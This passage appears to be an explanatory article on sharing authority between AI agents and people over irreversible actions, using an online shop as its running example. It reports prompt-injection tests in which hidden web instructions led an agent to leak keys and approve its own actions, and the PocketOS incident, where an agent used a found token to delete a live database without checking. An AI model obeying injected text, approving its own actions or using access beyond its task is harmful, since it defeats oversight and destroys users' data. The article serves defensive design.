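# Sharing authority between AI agents and people over irreversible actions

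## What it means to share authority over an action

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, sending messages, or making payments. Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers define and grade agents, attributes their new forms of autonomy to these models' ability to process ordinary language.

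The model only produces text. To get something done, it writes a request, called a tool call, that names a tool and gives exact arguments, such as "refund order 4471, 38 dollars". An ordinary program around the model reads the call and can run it, refuse it, or hold it until somebody agrees.

For most tool calls, it hardly matters whether the agent or a person decides. If a search turns up the wrong page, the agent can search again. But when an action is irreversible, whoever took it can neither restore what it changed nor make up for the loss. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, but one can be enough to cause serious harm, as the software company PocketOS found when an agent deleted its data. Sharing authority over such actions means deciding in advance which ones the agent may take alone, which need someone else's agreement,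 and which the designers can rebuild so that mistakes can be repaired.

An online shop might have one operations agent that answers customers, issues refunds, edits the customer database and maintains the servers that run the site. In a single morning, the agent may make payments, delete data and send external communications, all of which *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, Cloudflare's guide for developers who build agents on its platform, lists as high-stakes operations that need oversight.

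Permission rules allow or block individual tool calls, but a tool call does not always match what a person would call one action. A single database command can erase one customer's record or all of them, depending on its arguments. A mistaken apology to 9,000 customers may go out as 9,000 calls, each of which looks harmless.

### Five powers over one action

Authority over an action consists of at least five powers: to propose it, approve it, carry it out, cancel it before it takes effect, and undo it afterwards. Different parties can hold these powers. Suppose a customer writes that a $400 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent checks the order and proposes a refund, and the support manager approves it. A payment service carries it out, using credentials that the agent never sees. The shop sends its refunds in one batch at six in the evening, and until then the bookkeeper can remove any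 refund from the batch. After that, the money is on its way to the customer's card, and only the customer can undo the refund, by paying it back.

The person who can undo an action is easy to forget. Often that person is outside the organization, or no such person exists. Nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read, for example. For the customer database, it is whoever controls the backups. If the agent's credentials also give it access to the backups, one bad command can destroy both the records and the backups needed to restore them.

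It also matters who carries out the action. An agent that can only propose refunds cannot issue one without the manager. But an agent that holds the payment credentials and has instructions to ask first could still issue a refund without asking, by mistake or because a message misled it.

Another power is the power to change who holds these five. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates it with the question of whether a user named O'Hara can get at a certain file. To answer it, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. The shop has the same problem if the agent maintains the server that holds the rule against deleting customers, because the agent may be able to change the rule.

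### Three ways to divide control, and what they cost

Permission tiers, groups of actions that fall under the same rule about who must agree, take the least effort to run day to day. The shop might let the agent answer delivery questions and refund up to $50 alone, send larger refunds to the support manager, and require two people for database deletions. Applying the rules takes almost no effort, but writing them and keeping them current does, and they can miss harm that adds up across many actions. A limit of $50 per refund doesn't stop 300 refunds of $49, which total $14,700. A standing permission, an approval that someone gives in advance for a whole class of actions, therefore usually has a limit on total amount, number or time. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access afresh, and advised skepticism toward any scheme that saves effort by remembering an earlier check,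 as a standing permission does.

With a co-signature, or dual authorization, an action happens only if two separate parties agree to it. The two may be the agent and a person, or two people. Every action requires someone to stop, read and decide while the customer waits. The approver can also get it wrong by letting a bad action through (a miss) or blocking a good one (a false refusal). After enough harmless requests, people stop reading closely, which is called approval fatigue.

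Reversible design changes the action rather than the permissions. If "delete customer" only hides the record for 30 days (a soft delete), someone can undo a wrong deletion in a few minutes. Similarly, the shop's six o'clock batch gives refunds a veto window, a delay between decision and execution in which someone may cancel. Both take engineering effort, and the soft delete also takes storage and keeps data that a customer may have asked the shop to erase. Some effects have no reversible version. When the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop can at most offer compensation, a later action that makes up for some of the effect without restoring the earlier state.

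When the shop makes an action reversible, it can move that action to a looser tier, which leaves fewer requests for the people who sign.

### Two keys, and two jobs

Co-signature has an old justification in computer security. The eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper include separation of privilege, which holds that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this was relevant to computers. Once the mechanism is locked, the two keys can be kept apart and held by different programs, organizations or people, so that one accident, one lie or one disloyal employee is not enough to open it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention a user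 who wants a file to change only if two people agree, which is effectively a co-signature.

Programs are on that list of possible keyholders, so the principle allows an agent to hold one of the keys. But the argument depends on the keys being independent. Suppose a fraudster sends the shop a doctored photograph of a broken coffee machine. If the agent accepts it and the support manager reads only the agent's summary, the photograph has deceived both keyholders.

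Twelve years later, David Clark and David Wilson built a model of commercial security around a related idea, separation of duty. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) contrasts military systems, which mostly guard against leaks of secrets, with businesses, which mostly need to keep their records correct despite mistakes and fraud. In the model, users can change important data only by running certified programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. That rule addresses part of the O'Hara problem, since the people who set up the permissions cannot use them.

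Separation of privilege requires two separate permissions for one action. Separation of duty divides a process among several people so that none of them can complete a fraud alone. For example, when a customer returns goods, somebody has to record that the parcel arrived before the shop pays the refund. If the agent can both record the return and issue the refund, it can pay out for parcels that never came, and neither step will look wrong on its own. If only the warehouse can record returns, the agent can't do this alone.

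Duties can also be separated according to what people have already done, rather than by fixed job titles. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, answered Clark and Wilson with a commercial case of this *dynamic* separation of duty. For instance, any clerk may enter a payment and any clerk may release one, but nobody may release a payment that they entered. Nash and Poland also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It enforced a sensible separation of duty but failed both the US government's security criteria of the time and Clark and Wilson's own rules, so a sound arrangement need not fit any one formal model. Agents make the dynamic rule harder to apply, because a business can quickly start a second copy of the same model and treat it as a different clerk.

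### Levels of automation

Neither principle determines how much of a decision to hand to a machine. The usual scale for this comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people direct remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) and applies it to the broken coffee machine.

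| Level | What the computer does | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The manager handles the complaint alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | The agent lists refund, replacement, repair and voucher |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The agent lists refund and replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one | The agent recommends a refund, and the manager issues it |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The agent issues the refund once the manager clicks "approve" |
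| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refund goes out at six unless the manager stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The manager gets a notice of each refund |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The manager can ask for a list |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | The agent chooses which refunds to mention |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The manager has no part in it |

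The National Research Council applied this scale only to choosing decisions and actions, and gave the gathering of information a separate scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) extended the split to four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level. The shop's agent might read order histories without supervision but still need a person's approval before any money moves. They also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A manager who used to write refunds and now approves them has a different job, and may not be better at it.

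The National Research Council also proposed that the more uncertain and risky a task's consequences are, the lower the ceiling on its level of automation should be. The result is predictable when a computer hands an aircraft over to the next controller, but less so when it sends an instruction to a pilot, who may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The same caution suits irreversible actions, although their effects can be entirely predictable, as when the only backup is deleted.

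Researchers have since drawn up shorter scales for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent turns to an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent, and the user may set these conditions beforehand. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organizations build for themselves, uses the same five levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) derives its own five levels from four dimensions of authority, then matches them to ranges on the 1978 scale.

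The shop's agent could reasonably work at level 7 when it answers a delivery question and at level 4 when it works with the customer database, so a single label for the whole agent is not precise enough. Five powers, each held by either the agent or a person, already allow 32 arrangements, more than a ten-point scale can distinguish.

### Acting on approval and acting on silence

If the manager is away, an agent at level 6 still issues the refund it proposed, while an agent at level 5 does not. These levels are next to each other in the table and would look much the same in a demonstration, where the manager is there to look at the proposed refund before it goes out.

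Temporal, a company whose software keeps long-running programs alive through interruptions, publishes a sample agent that works at level 5 for risky actions. When a language model proposes a risky action, the program pauses, for days if necessary. It carries out the action if a person approves, and cancels it if the person rejects it or the time runs out. A veto window uses the same timer, but the action goes ahead if the time runs out.

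Some invented numbers show what hangs on this. Say the agent proposes 200 deletions of customer records a month, 2 of them wrong, and the person in charge opens 90% of the requests and judges those perfectly. Of the 20 that she never opens, on average 19.8 are fine and 0.2 are wrong. If the agent needs her approval, the shop suffers 19.8 delayed deletions a month. If the agent needs only her silence, the shop suffers 0.2 wrongful ones, or about one every five months. So approval is the better rule if a wrongful deletion costs more than 99 times as much as a delay. More generally, let *p* be the share of proposals that are bad, *H* the harm from a bad action and *D* the cost of holding up a good one. Approval wins when

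*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*

The share of requests that she opens does not affect which rule is better, because reading more of them reduces both kinds of loss in the same proportion. *H* does affect it. A soft delete reduces *H* from the loss of a customer's history to a few minutes' work, and a veto window may then be good enough, but *H* stays the same if the action is irreversible.

This arithmetic makes approval look safer than it is, because it assumes that nobody approves a request without reading it. A manager with forty requests in the queue may click "approve" on all of them without reading them, and then level 5 protects the shop no better than level 6 would. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for its approver level.

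Approval has another advantage, which Saltzer and Schroeder described under the principle of fail-safe defaults. Under that principle, access is denied unless stated conditions grant it. A mechanism built this way tends to fail by refusing something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas one that works by exclusion tends to fail by letting something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the shop's "approve" button stops working, customers will be complaining about their refunds by the next morning, but a broken "veto" button could go undetected until somebody needs it.

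Sometimes delay does the greater harm. If a server's disk is filling up at night and the engineer on call does not answer, *D* is the loss of the whole site, and a rule that treats silence as refusal guarantees that loss. Designers provide for such cases with emergency access, which permits and records actions taken without the usual approval.

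## Listing an agent's actions and judging which can be undone

The choice between approval and a veto window depends largely on whether anyone can repair the damage from a bad action. So before the shop divides authority over its agent's actions, it has to know what they are and which ones someone could undo.

### Making the list

The list should start from the agent's tools rather than its job description, because the agent can do anything the tools accept. For each tool, the designer writes down every argument and the full range of values it accepts. A tool called "update order" may accept a new delivery address or a price of zero. Tools that take free text, such as database commands, need the most care because one argument can express almost any action.

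The designer then writes down what a successful call changes, including changes outside the tool's own system. Canceling an order changes its status, but it may also release the stock, tell the warehouse to stop packing and email the customer. An entry that reads "status: canceled" leaves out the email, which nobody can take back.

For each change, the designer asks who could restore the earlier state, from what saved information, and by when. A usable answer is "the engineer, from last night's backup, within 30 days". Just saying "we have backups" is too vague, because the backups may lack the latest records, expire too soon, or be accessible only to someone who has left the company. If nobody can name the person, the copy and the deadline, it is safest to list the change as irreversible.

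### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the answers into five reversibility classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
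| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

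An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent can already write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition. For example, it can record that a coffee machine used to cost $400, but it doesn't give the agent permission to reset the price, and customers have already seen the wrong one.

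An action's class depends on who takes it. If only the engineer can restore a deleted record, the deletion is R3 for the agent, even if the engineer could restore it in five minutes. A call with several effects takes the class of the effect that is hardest to undo. A call that the classifier doesn't recognize counts as R4.

### Deleting a message does not undo it

If the agent emails one customer's address to another, some mail systems would let the shop remove the message from the recipient's mailbox, but this doesn't restore the first customer's privacy if the recipient has already read the address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, and no backup can lower that class. Devvret Rishi, who manages AI at Rubrik, a company with a rollback feature for agents, said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers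 and actions beyond a company's own "four walls" are harder to undo.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate apps through the screen, treats a mistaken notification the same way.

Each view is right about some emails. If the agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, a correction repairs nearly all the harm, but it can't repair the harm from the leaked address. The shop uses one "send email" tool for both and has to label it before anyone knows what the emails will contain, so R4 is the better default.

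### Ten actions at the shop

The table below classifies ten of the agent's actions. It assumes that the shop makes nightly backups, keeps them for 30 days, and lets only the engineer restore from them.

| Action | What it changes | Who can restore it, how and until when | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing | No need | R0 |
| Correct an internal note on an order | The text of the note | The agent, from the note's version history, at any time | R1 |
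| Save a draft reply to a customer | Adds a draft | The agent, by deleting the draft, until someone sends it | R1 |
| Book a courier to collect a return | Commits the shop to a pickup | The agent, by canceling for $5, until the driver sets out | R2 |
| Order $10,000 of coffee machines | Commits the shop to a purchase | The agent, by canceling for a 10% fee, within 48 hours | R2 |
| Add a $400 refund to the evening batch | Sends money at six o'clock | The bookkeeper until six, and then only the customer | R3 |
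| Delete one customer's record | Removes the record | The engineer, from a backup, within 30 days, without that day's changes | R3 |
| Restart the web server | Takes the site offline for two minutes | The site comes back, but the missed orders may not | R3 |
| Email a customer a delivery date | What the customer knows | Nobody | R4 |
| Delete old backups to free disk space | Destroys the only copies of some past data | Nobody | R4 |

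Some of these classes depend on choices the shop could change. For example, a refund would be R1 until six if the agent could withdraw its own refunds and nobody told the customer before then.

The courier booking's classification is debatable because the booking also gives the courier the customer's address. Waghmare and Sufi's convention is to ignore incidental notifications like this and judge the booking by whether the shop can cancel it. Someone who counted every outside observer would classify the booking as R4.

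### One tool, several classes

The shop's database tool can read one order (R0), correct a note (R1) or erase every customer's record. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then write rules that lower the class for particular arguments. They advise that each rule describe a narrow form of call known to be safe, rather than check that dangerous words are absent. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes it.

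The software chose the expected class in all 738 checks of these rules. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, but not whether the rules are right.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the call's arguments. The shop's order for coffee machines is compensable on Monday but may be binding by Thursday. In Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests, a documented undo command for saved code worked in ordinary cases but failed to restore everything when a merge was pending. A designer can sometimes move an action into a more reversible class by having the system save a copy first, but the action keeps its original class unless the system confirms that the copy exists before the call runs.

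### Reversible does not mean harmless

The shop needs to record how bad a mistake would be separately from whether anyone could undo it. A delivery-date email is R4, but the shop would only have to apologize for a mistake in it, whereas a mistake in the coffee machine order, which is only R2, would cost $1,000 in fees. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that classifies every action on both scales. Huang and Zhou warn that too coarse a classification blocks safe actions, while one that is too fine is hard to maintain.

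If the shop followed the suggested rule for R4 literally, a person would have to approve every delivery date. An experiment shows what a gate based on reversibility alone can cost. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built one that looks for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it, and scores what it finds from 0 to 1. An exact undo scores *w*, the confidence that a human expert has assigned to it, and compensation scores

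*w*(1 − *loss*)

where *loss* is the expert's rating of what the compensation fails to recover. With full confidence and a loss of 0.1, canceling the coffee machines would score 0.9. Effects on the outside world, such as emails, score 0. The gate refuses anything below 0.8.

The approach was tested with six models on simulated customer service. The average task reward rose for four models on airline tasks but fell for five on retail tasks, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. The reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so some of the refusals may have been worthwhile. Still, a shop would struggle to use an agent that gets half as much done, and it could have the agent send such actions to a person instead of refusing them.

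### What tools publish about themselves

A designer with hundreds of tools may hope that somebody has already done this work. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The programs that offer the tools, called servers, can attach four yes-or-no hints to each one:

- *read-only*: the tool changes nothing
- *destructive*: it may destroy or overwrite something, rather than only add
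- *idempotent*: repeating the same call has no further effect
- *open-world*: it may deal with outside parties

If a tool has no hints, the client (the program that runs the agent) should assume by default that the tool can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

None of the four hints indicates whether anyone can undo a tool's effect. A tool that permanently deletes a record is idempotent, because deleting the record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but it is also irreversible.

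Another problem is that a malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during its design how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. As a compromise, the protocol calls every flag a hint and requires clients to distrust hints from unknown servers. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends using hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt, and using network controls or sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) where somebody needs a guarantee.

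Waghmare and Sufi measured how much the hints leave out. With AI assistance, they built a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers and gave each a draft class, with 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. They therefore rated more than half of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because that figure is a share of calls rather than tools, and an agent may read a hundred orders for each email it sends.

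For 481 of the tools, verified hints could be translated into a class and compared with the class in the registry. The two classes differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The hints gave the stricter class for 85 of these and the looser one for 33. All 13 compensable tools in the comparison were among the 118, because no combination of hints expresses compensation.

Suppose a shop required approval for tools rated R2 or higher. If it relied on the hints, it would require approval for 41 tools that are rated below R2 in the registry, and would not require it for 20 that are rated R2 or higher there. Ten of those 20 carry a read-only hint, although the registry lists them as irreversible. The registry's labels are themselves drafts, so this comparison can't show whether the hint or the label is right for any of these tools.

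### How well do the labels hold up?

Sufi checked the drafts by reviewing 150 tools, chosen so that every class was well represented. He left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

Most of the disagreement was in the three middle classes, R1 to R3. Sufi's rating matched for 28 of the 34 tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but for only 17 of the 80 he rated in the middle classes. In R1 it matched for one tool out of 31. Disagreement about R1 is a problem because in that class the agent may act first and tell someone afterwards. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

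The 51% match rate understates agreement across the registry because contested classes make up a far larger share of the sample. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the rate to about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and, for 139 of the ratings, approved an AI's proposals in batches. The practical lesson for a shop is to trust an R1 label only after somebody has tried undoing the action.

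### Letting a model judge the unclear cases

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which agents browse the web, write code and handle files for a user. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model looks at the proposed click and the history of the task and decides whether to ask the user.

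This approach takes much less work than a registry, and it can handle actions that no fixed label fits, such as a click, which could select either "Show details" or "Buy now". But the labels don't record who could repair a mistake or how. The model's instructions also mix reversibility with severity, since they require approval if an action is irreversible or potentially harmful, and whenever the model is unsure.

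Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 adversarial scenarios, such as web pages with hidden instructions to steal the user's keys. None of the attacks worked in the default configuration. But the guard was only one of the protections, since users also approve the agent's plans and the agents run in a sandbox without the user's files or logins. In one scenario, the agent printed the system settings where secret keys are often stored, and it would have leaked them if the sandbox had contained any.

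With the protections off, hidden instructions got the agent to leak private keys. They also got it to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions, which is another instance of the O'Hara problem.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, while two would have accepted more approvals than strictly needed. People did want to approve payments. These reactions help in deciding how many approvals to request, but they don't show whether the guard requests the right ones. The runs on standard benchmarks can't show this either, because the guard approved everything automatically. The researchers did not measure how often the labels or the model's judgments were correct.

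### When harmless steps add up

Both methods mostly classify one call at a time, so they can miss losses that result from several calls together. Suppose the shop's agent saves money by keeping backups for one day instead of 30. Anyone can change the setting back. The next morning, the agent deletes 200 customer records that look like duplicates, and the engineer could still restore them from a backup. Two days later, the engineer finds out that the records belonged to real customers, but the backups that contained them are gone.

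Kang and colleagues score a sequence of actions by its weakest step, so one irreversible step fails the whole sequence. This method would miss the backup problem, where each step passes on its own, unless somebody had made "a backup will still exist" a condition for undoing a deletion. A budget for the total still helps against many small steps, like the $49 refunds.

Tools that are safe separately can also leak data when combined. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. A tool that searches email is safe enough until the same agent can also read a stranger's web page and send messages, because the page may contain instructions to search for passwords and send them on. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog post, users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the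 risk depends on the whole session and a label on a single tool can't describe it.

Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a guard for this. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted the points where it would have stopped to ask. The runs came from two public test suites, and 949 contained planted malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could tie the attack to a particular action in 29 of those.

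| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard and the simple write rule differ on 11 attacks, all in a simulated workplace chat. Each difference depends on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This is reasonable, since the address that an agent requests can carry data to the site's owner. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard's score fell to 18.

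A replay also can't show what would have happened after the pause. The person might have approved the attack, or the agent might have found another way to carry it out. The recordings cover only one model, and they leave out the 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could not tie to an action. So 29 out of 29 means that somebody would have had the chance to refuse in those cases, and it isn't a general rate of prevention.

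The finer classes did not reduce the number of requests either. In the 456 retail runs, which are closest to the shop's work, the guard and the write rule each triggered 776 requests. Across all domains, 770 of the harmless runs had originally succeeded, and only 119 of those would have finished under the guard without triggering a request.

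## Making actions reversible before deciding who approves them

To get fewer approval requests, the shop has to change the actions themselves, since better labels don't reduce the number of requests. It makes sense to make these changes before choosing approvers.

| Technique | At the shop | Class before | Class after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes an email but can't send it | R4 | R1 for the draft; sending is still R4 |
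| Staging copy | The agent tries a database change on a copy | R3 | R1 on the copy; the live change is still R3 |
| Snapshot | The system copies the staff handbook before the agent rewrites it | R4, if no other copy exists | R1 if the agent can put the copy back, R3 if only the engineer can |
| Soft delete | A deleted customer record stays hidden for 30 days | R3 | R1 for 30 days, if the agent can unhide it |
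| Veto window | A refund waits until six o'clock | R3 | R1 until six, if the agent can withdraw it and the customer hasn't heard; then R3 |
| Compensation | Each step of an exchange has a matching step that cancels it | R3 | R2 |

### Drafts and staging copies

Saving an email as a draft separates writing it from sending it. The agent writes and saves the email, but sending it takes a separate call, which the agent may not be allowed to make. Sending is still irreversible, but a person can read the whole message first, and the agent can revise it repeatedly without interrupting anyone.

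A staging copy does the same for a system. The engineer copies the database, the agent changes the copy, and the engineer compares the two before applying the change to the live database. Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases, offers something similar. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's "staged changes" collect proposed changes and show the user what would be different. The changes take effect only when the user deploys them, and the user can discard any of them first.

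The copy has to be fully separate from the live system. If the shop's test database contains real email addresses and the test server can send mail, a trial message to all customers will actually reach them.

### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of whatever a call would alter. The system saves and checks the snapshot before running the call, then keeps it for a fixed time somewhere the agent can't delete it.

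*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) builds reversibility into a design that separates the model from the program that runs its tool calls. Before that program overwrites a file, changes a setting or writes to a database, a component called Chronicle saves the affected data. The model has no access to Chronicle, so an attacker who takes over the model can't destroy the copies. Fokou intends the copies for undoing harmful calls that get past the system's checks, and concedes that they may not help with sent emails or calls to outside services. The checks blocked 98.9% of 280 test attacks, but this figure doesn't measure how well Chronicle restores data.

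Saving a copy beforehand also seems to work better than devising an undo afterwards. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote an agent's instructions. Putting back the saved instructions restored the agent's old behavior, to within the usual variation between runs. When the optimizer had to write an undo without seeing the old instructions, agreement with the original agent was about 0.16 lower, on a scale where two runs of the same agent score at least 0.95. The study tried only three such undos, all much alike, and tested them on different tasks from the saved copy.

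### Restoring a copy can erase later work

Suppose the agent garbles a paragraph of the staff handbook at nine, and the bookkeeper adds a page about expenses at eleven. If at noon the engineer restores the copy from before the agent's edit, this removes the agent's mistake but also deletes the bookkeeper's page.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit in this situation. The first restores the whole file. The second restores it only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only what the agent changed. Each result in the table was the same for all four test files.

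| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Also erases the later edit | Changes nothing | Undoes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edits the same line | Also erases the later edit | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

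Restoring the whole file therefore erased the later work in all eight cases where there was any. The merge kept the later work every time, but when the edits overlapped, it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix. The four files were variations on one short text, and the edits were made one after another, so the test doesn't cover two people saving at once.

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and deleting the table also deleted that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a test that compared only the before and after states would have passed.

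An undo can avoid overwriting someone's later edit by checking the current value first. If the agent changed a price from $400 to $40, the undo should restore $400 only if the price is still $40. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this kind of conditional undo reversed the agent's change when someone had since edited a different row, and left the row alone when someone had edited the same one.

They also tested closing a browser tab with unsaved text, which is less obviously destructive. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor, with buttons for bold and italics, was lost in all three. If the page had saved every edit in the browser's local storage, the text came back in all three. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the browser may not explain the difference, but "close tab" clearly doesn't belong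 to one reversibility class. If the shop's agent writes replies in a web page, somebody should close a tab halfway through a reply and see what comes back.

### Soft deletes and veto windows

With a soft delete, the delete command only marks the record with the date. Searches and web pages skip marked records, a restore command removes the mark, and a nightly program permanently erases anything marked more than 30 days ago. The agent can have the delete command and perhaps the restore command. If it can also erase marked records early, for example when the disk is full, the soft delete protects very little.

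A veto window delays the action itself. The system records what it will do and when, notifies someone who can cancel, and checks for a cancellation just before it acts.

A soft delete takes effect immediately as far as users can tell, so someone may notice a mistaken one when a page breaks or a customer can't log in. A refund waiting in a batch has no visible effect yet, so somebody has to review it to catch a mistake before the money is sent.

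How long the window should last depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. If they notice them at a steady rate, after *m* days on average, the share still unnoticed when a window of *w* days closes is

*e*^(−*w*/*m*)

For mistakes that take a day to notice on average, a 48-hour window misses about 14%. If the average is ten days, as it might be for the record of a customer who rarely orders, 48 hours misses 82% and 30 days misses 5%. Real mistakes won't match these figures exactly, but they suggest that a window suitable for a crashed website may be far too short for a customer record.

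### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Railway hosted the database, and the two companies agree on the main events. The agent found a Railway access token in a file on the machine where it was working. It used the token to send a single command to delete the volume (a virtual disk) that held the database, and Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately.

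Much of the rest comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. It identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything.

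Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This may well be right, but a language model's explanation after the fact is generated text rather than a record of what caused the command, so the command itself is much better evidence.

The two companies describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted with it, and he quoted a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings, so he spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

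Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore the data. Each company had a reason to stress the other's mistakes, and Crane wrote his post before he knew the data could be recovered.

Railway recovered the data that weekend. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the data was restored 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane gave the same figure. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had complained in a post that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. So most of the delay was in reaching someone who could help. The deletion was an R3 action, although it had looked like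 R4 to PocketOS.

Railway already had a soft delete that gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, but deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, had no delay. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. That would probably have been enough in this case, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. But a business that closes for the weekend could miss a 48-hour window that starts on Friday afternoon.

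An action is reversible only if it can be undone whichever way the agent performs it. If the shop's "delete customer" button only hides a record, but the shop's agent can send commands straight to the database, the agent can bypass this soft delete and erase the record permanently. Narrower credentials would also have helped PocketOS by limiting which data the agent could delete, but they wouldn't have made the deletion reversible.

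### Backups that nobody has tried

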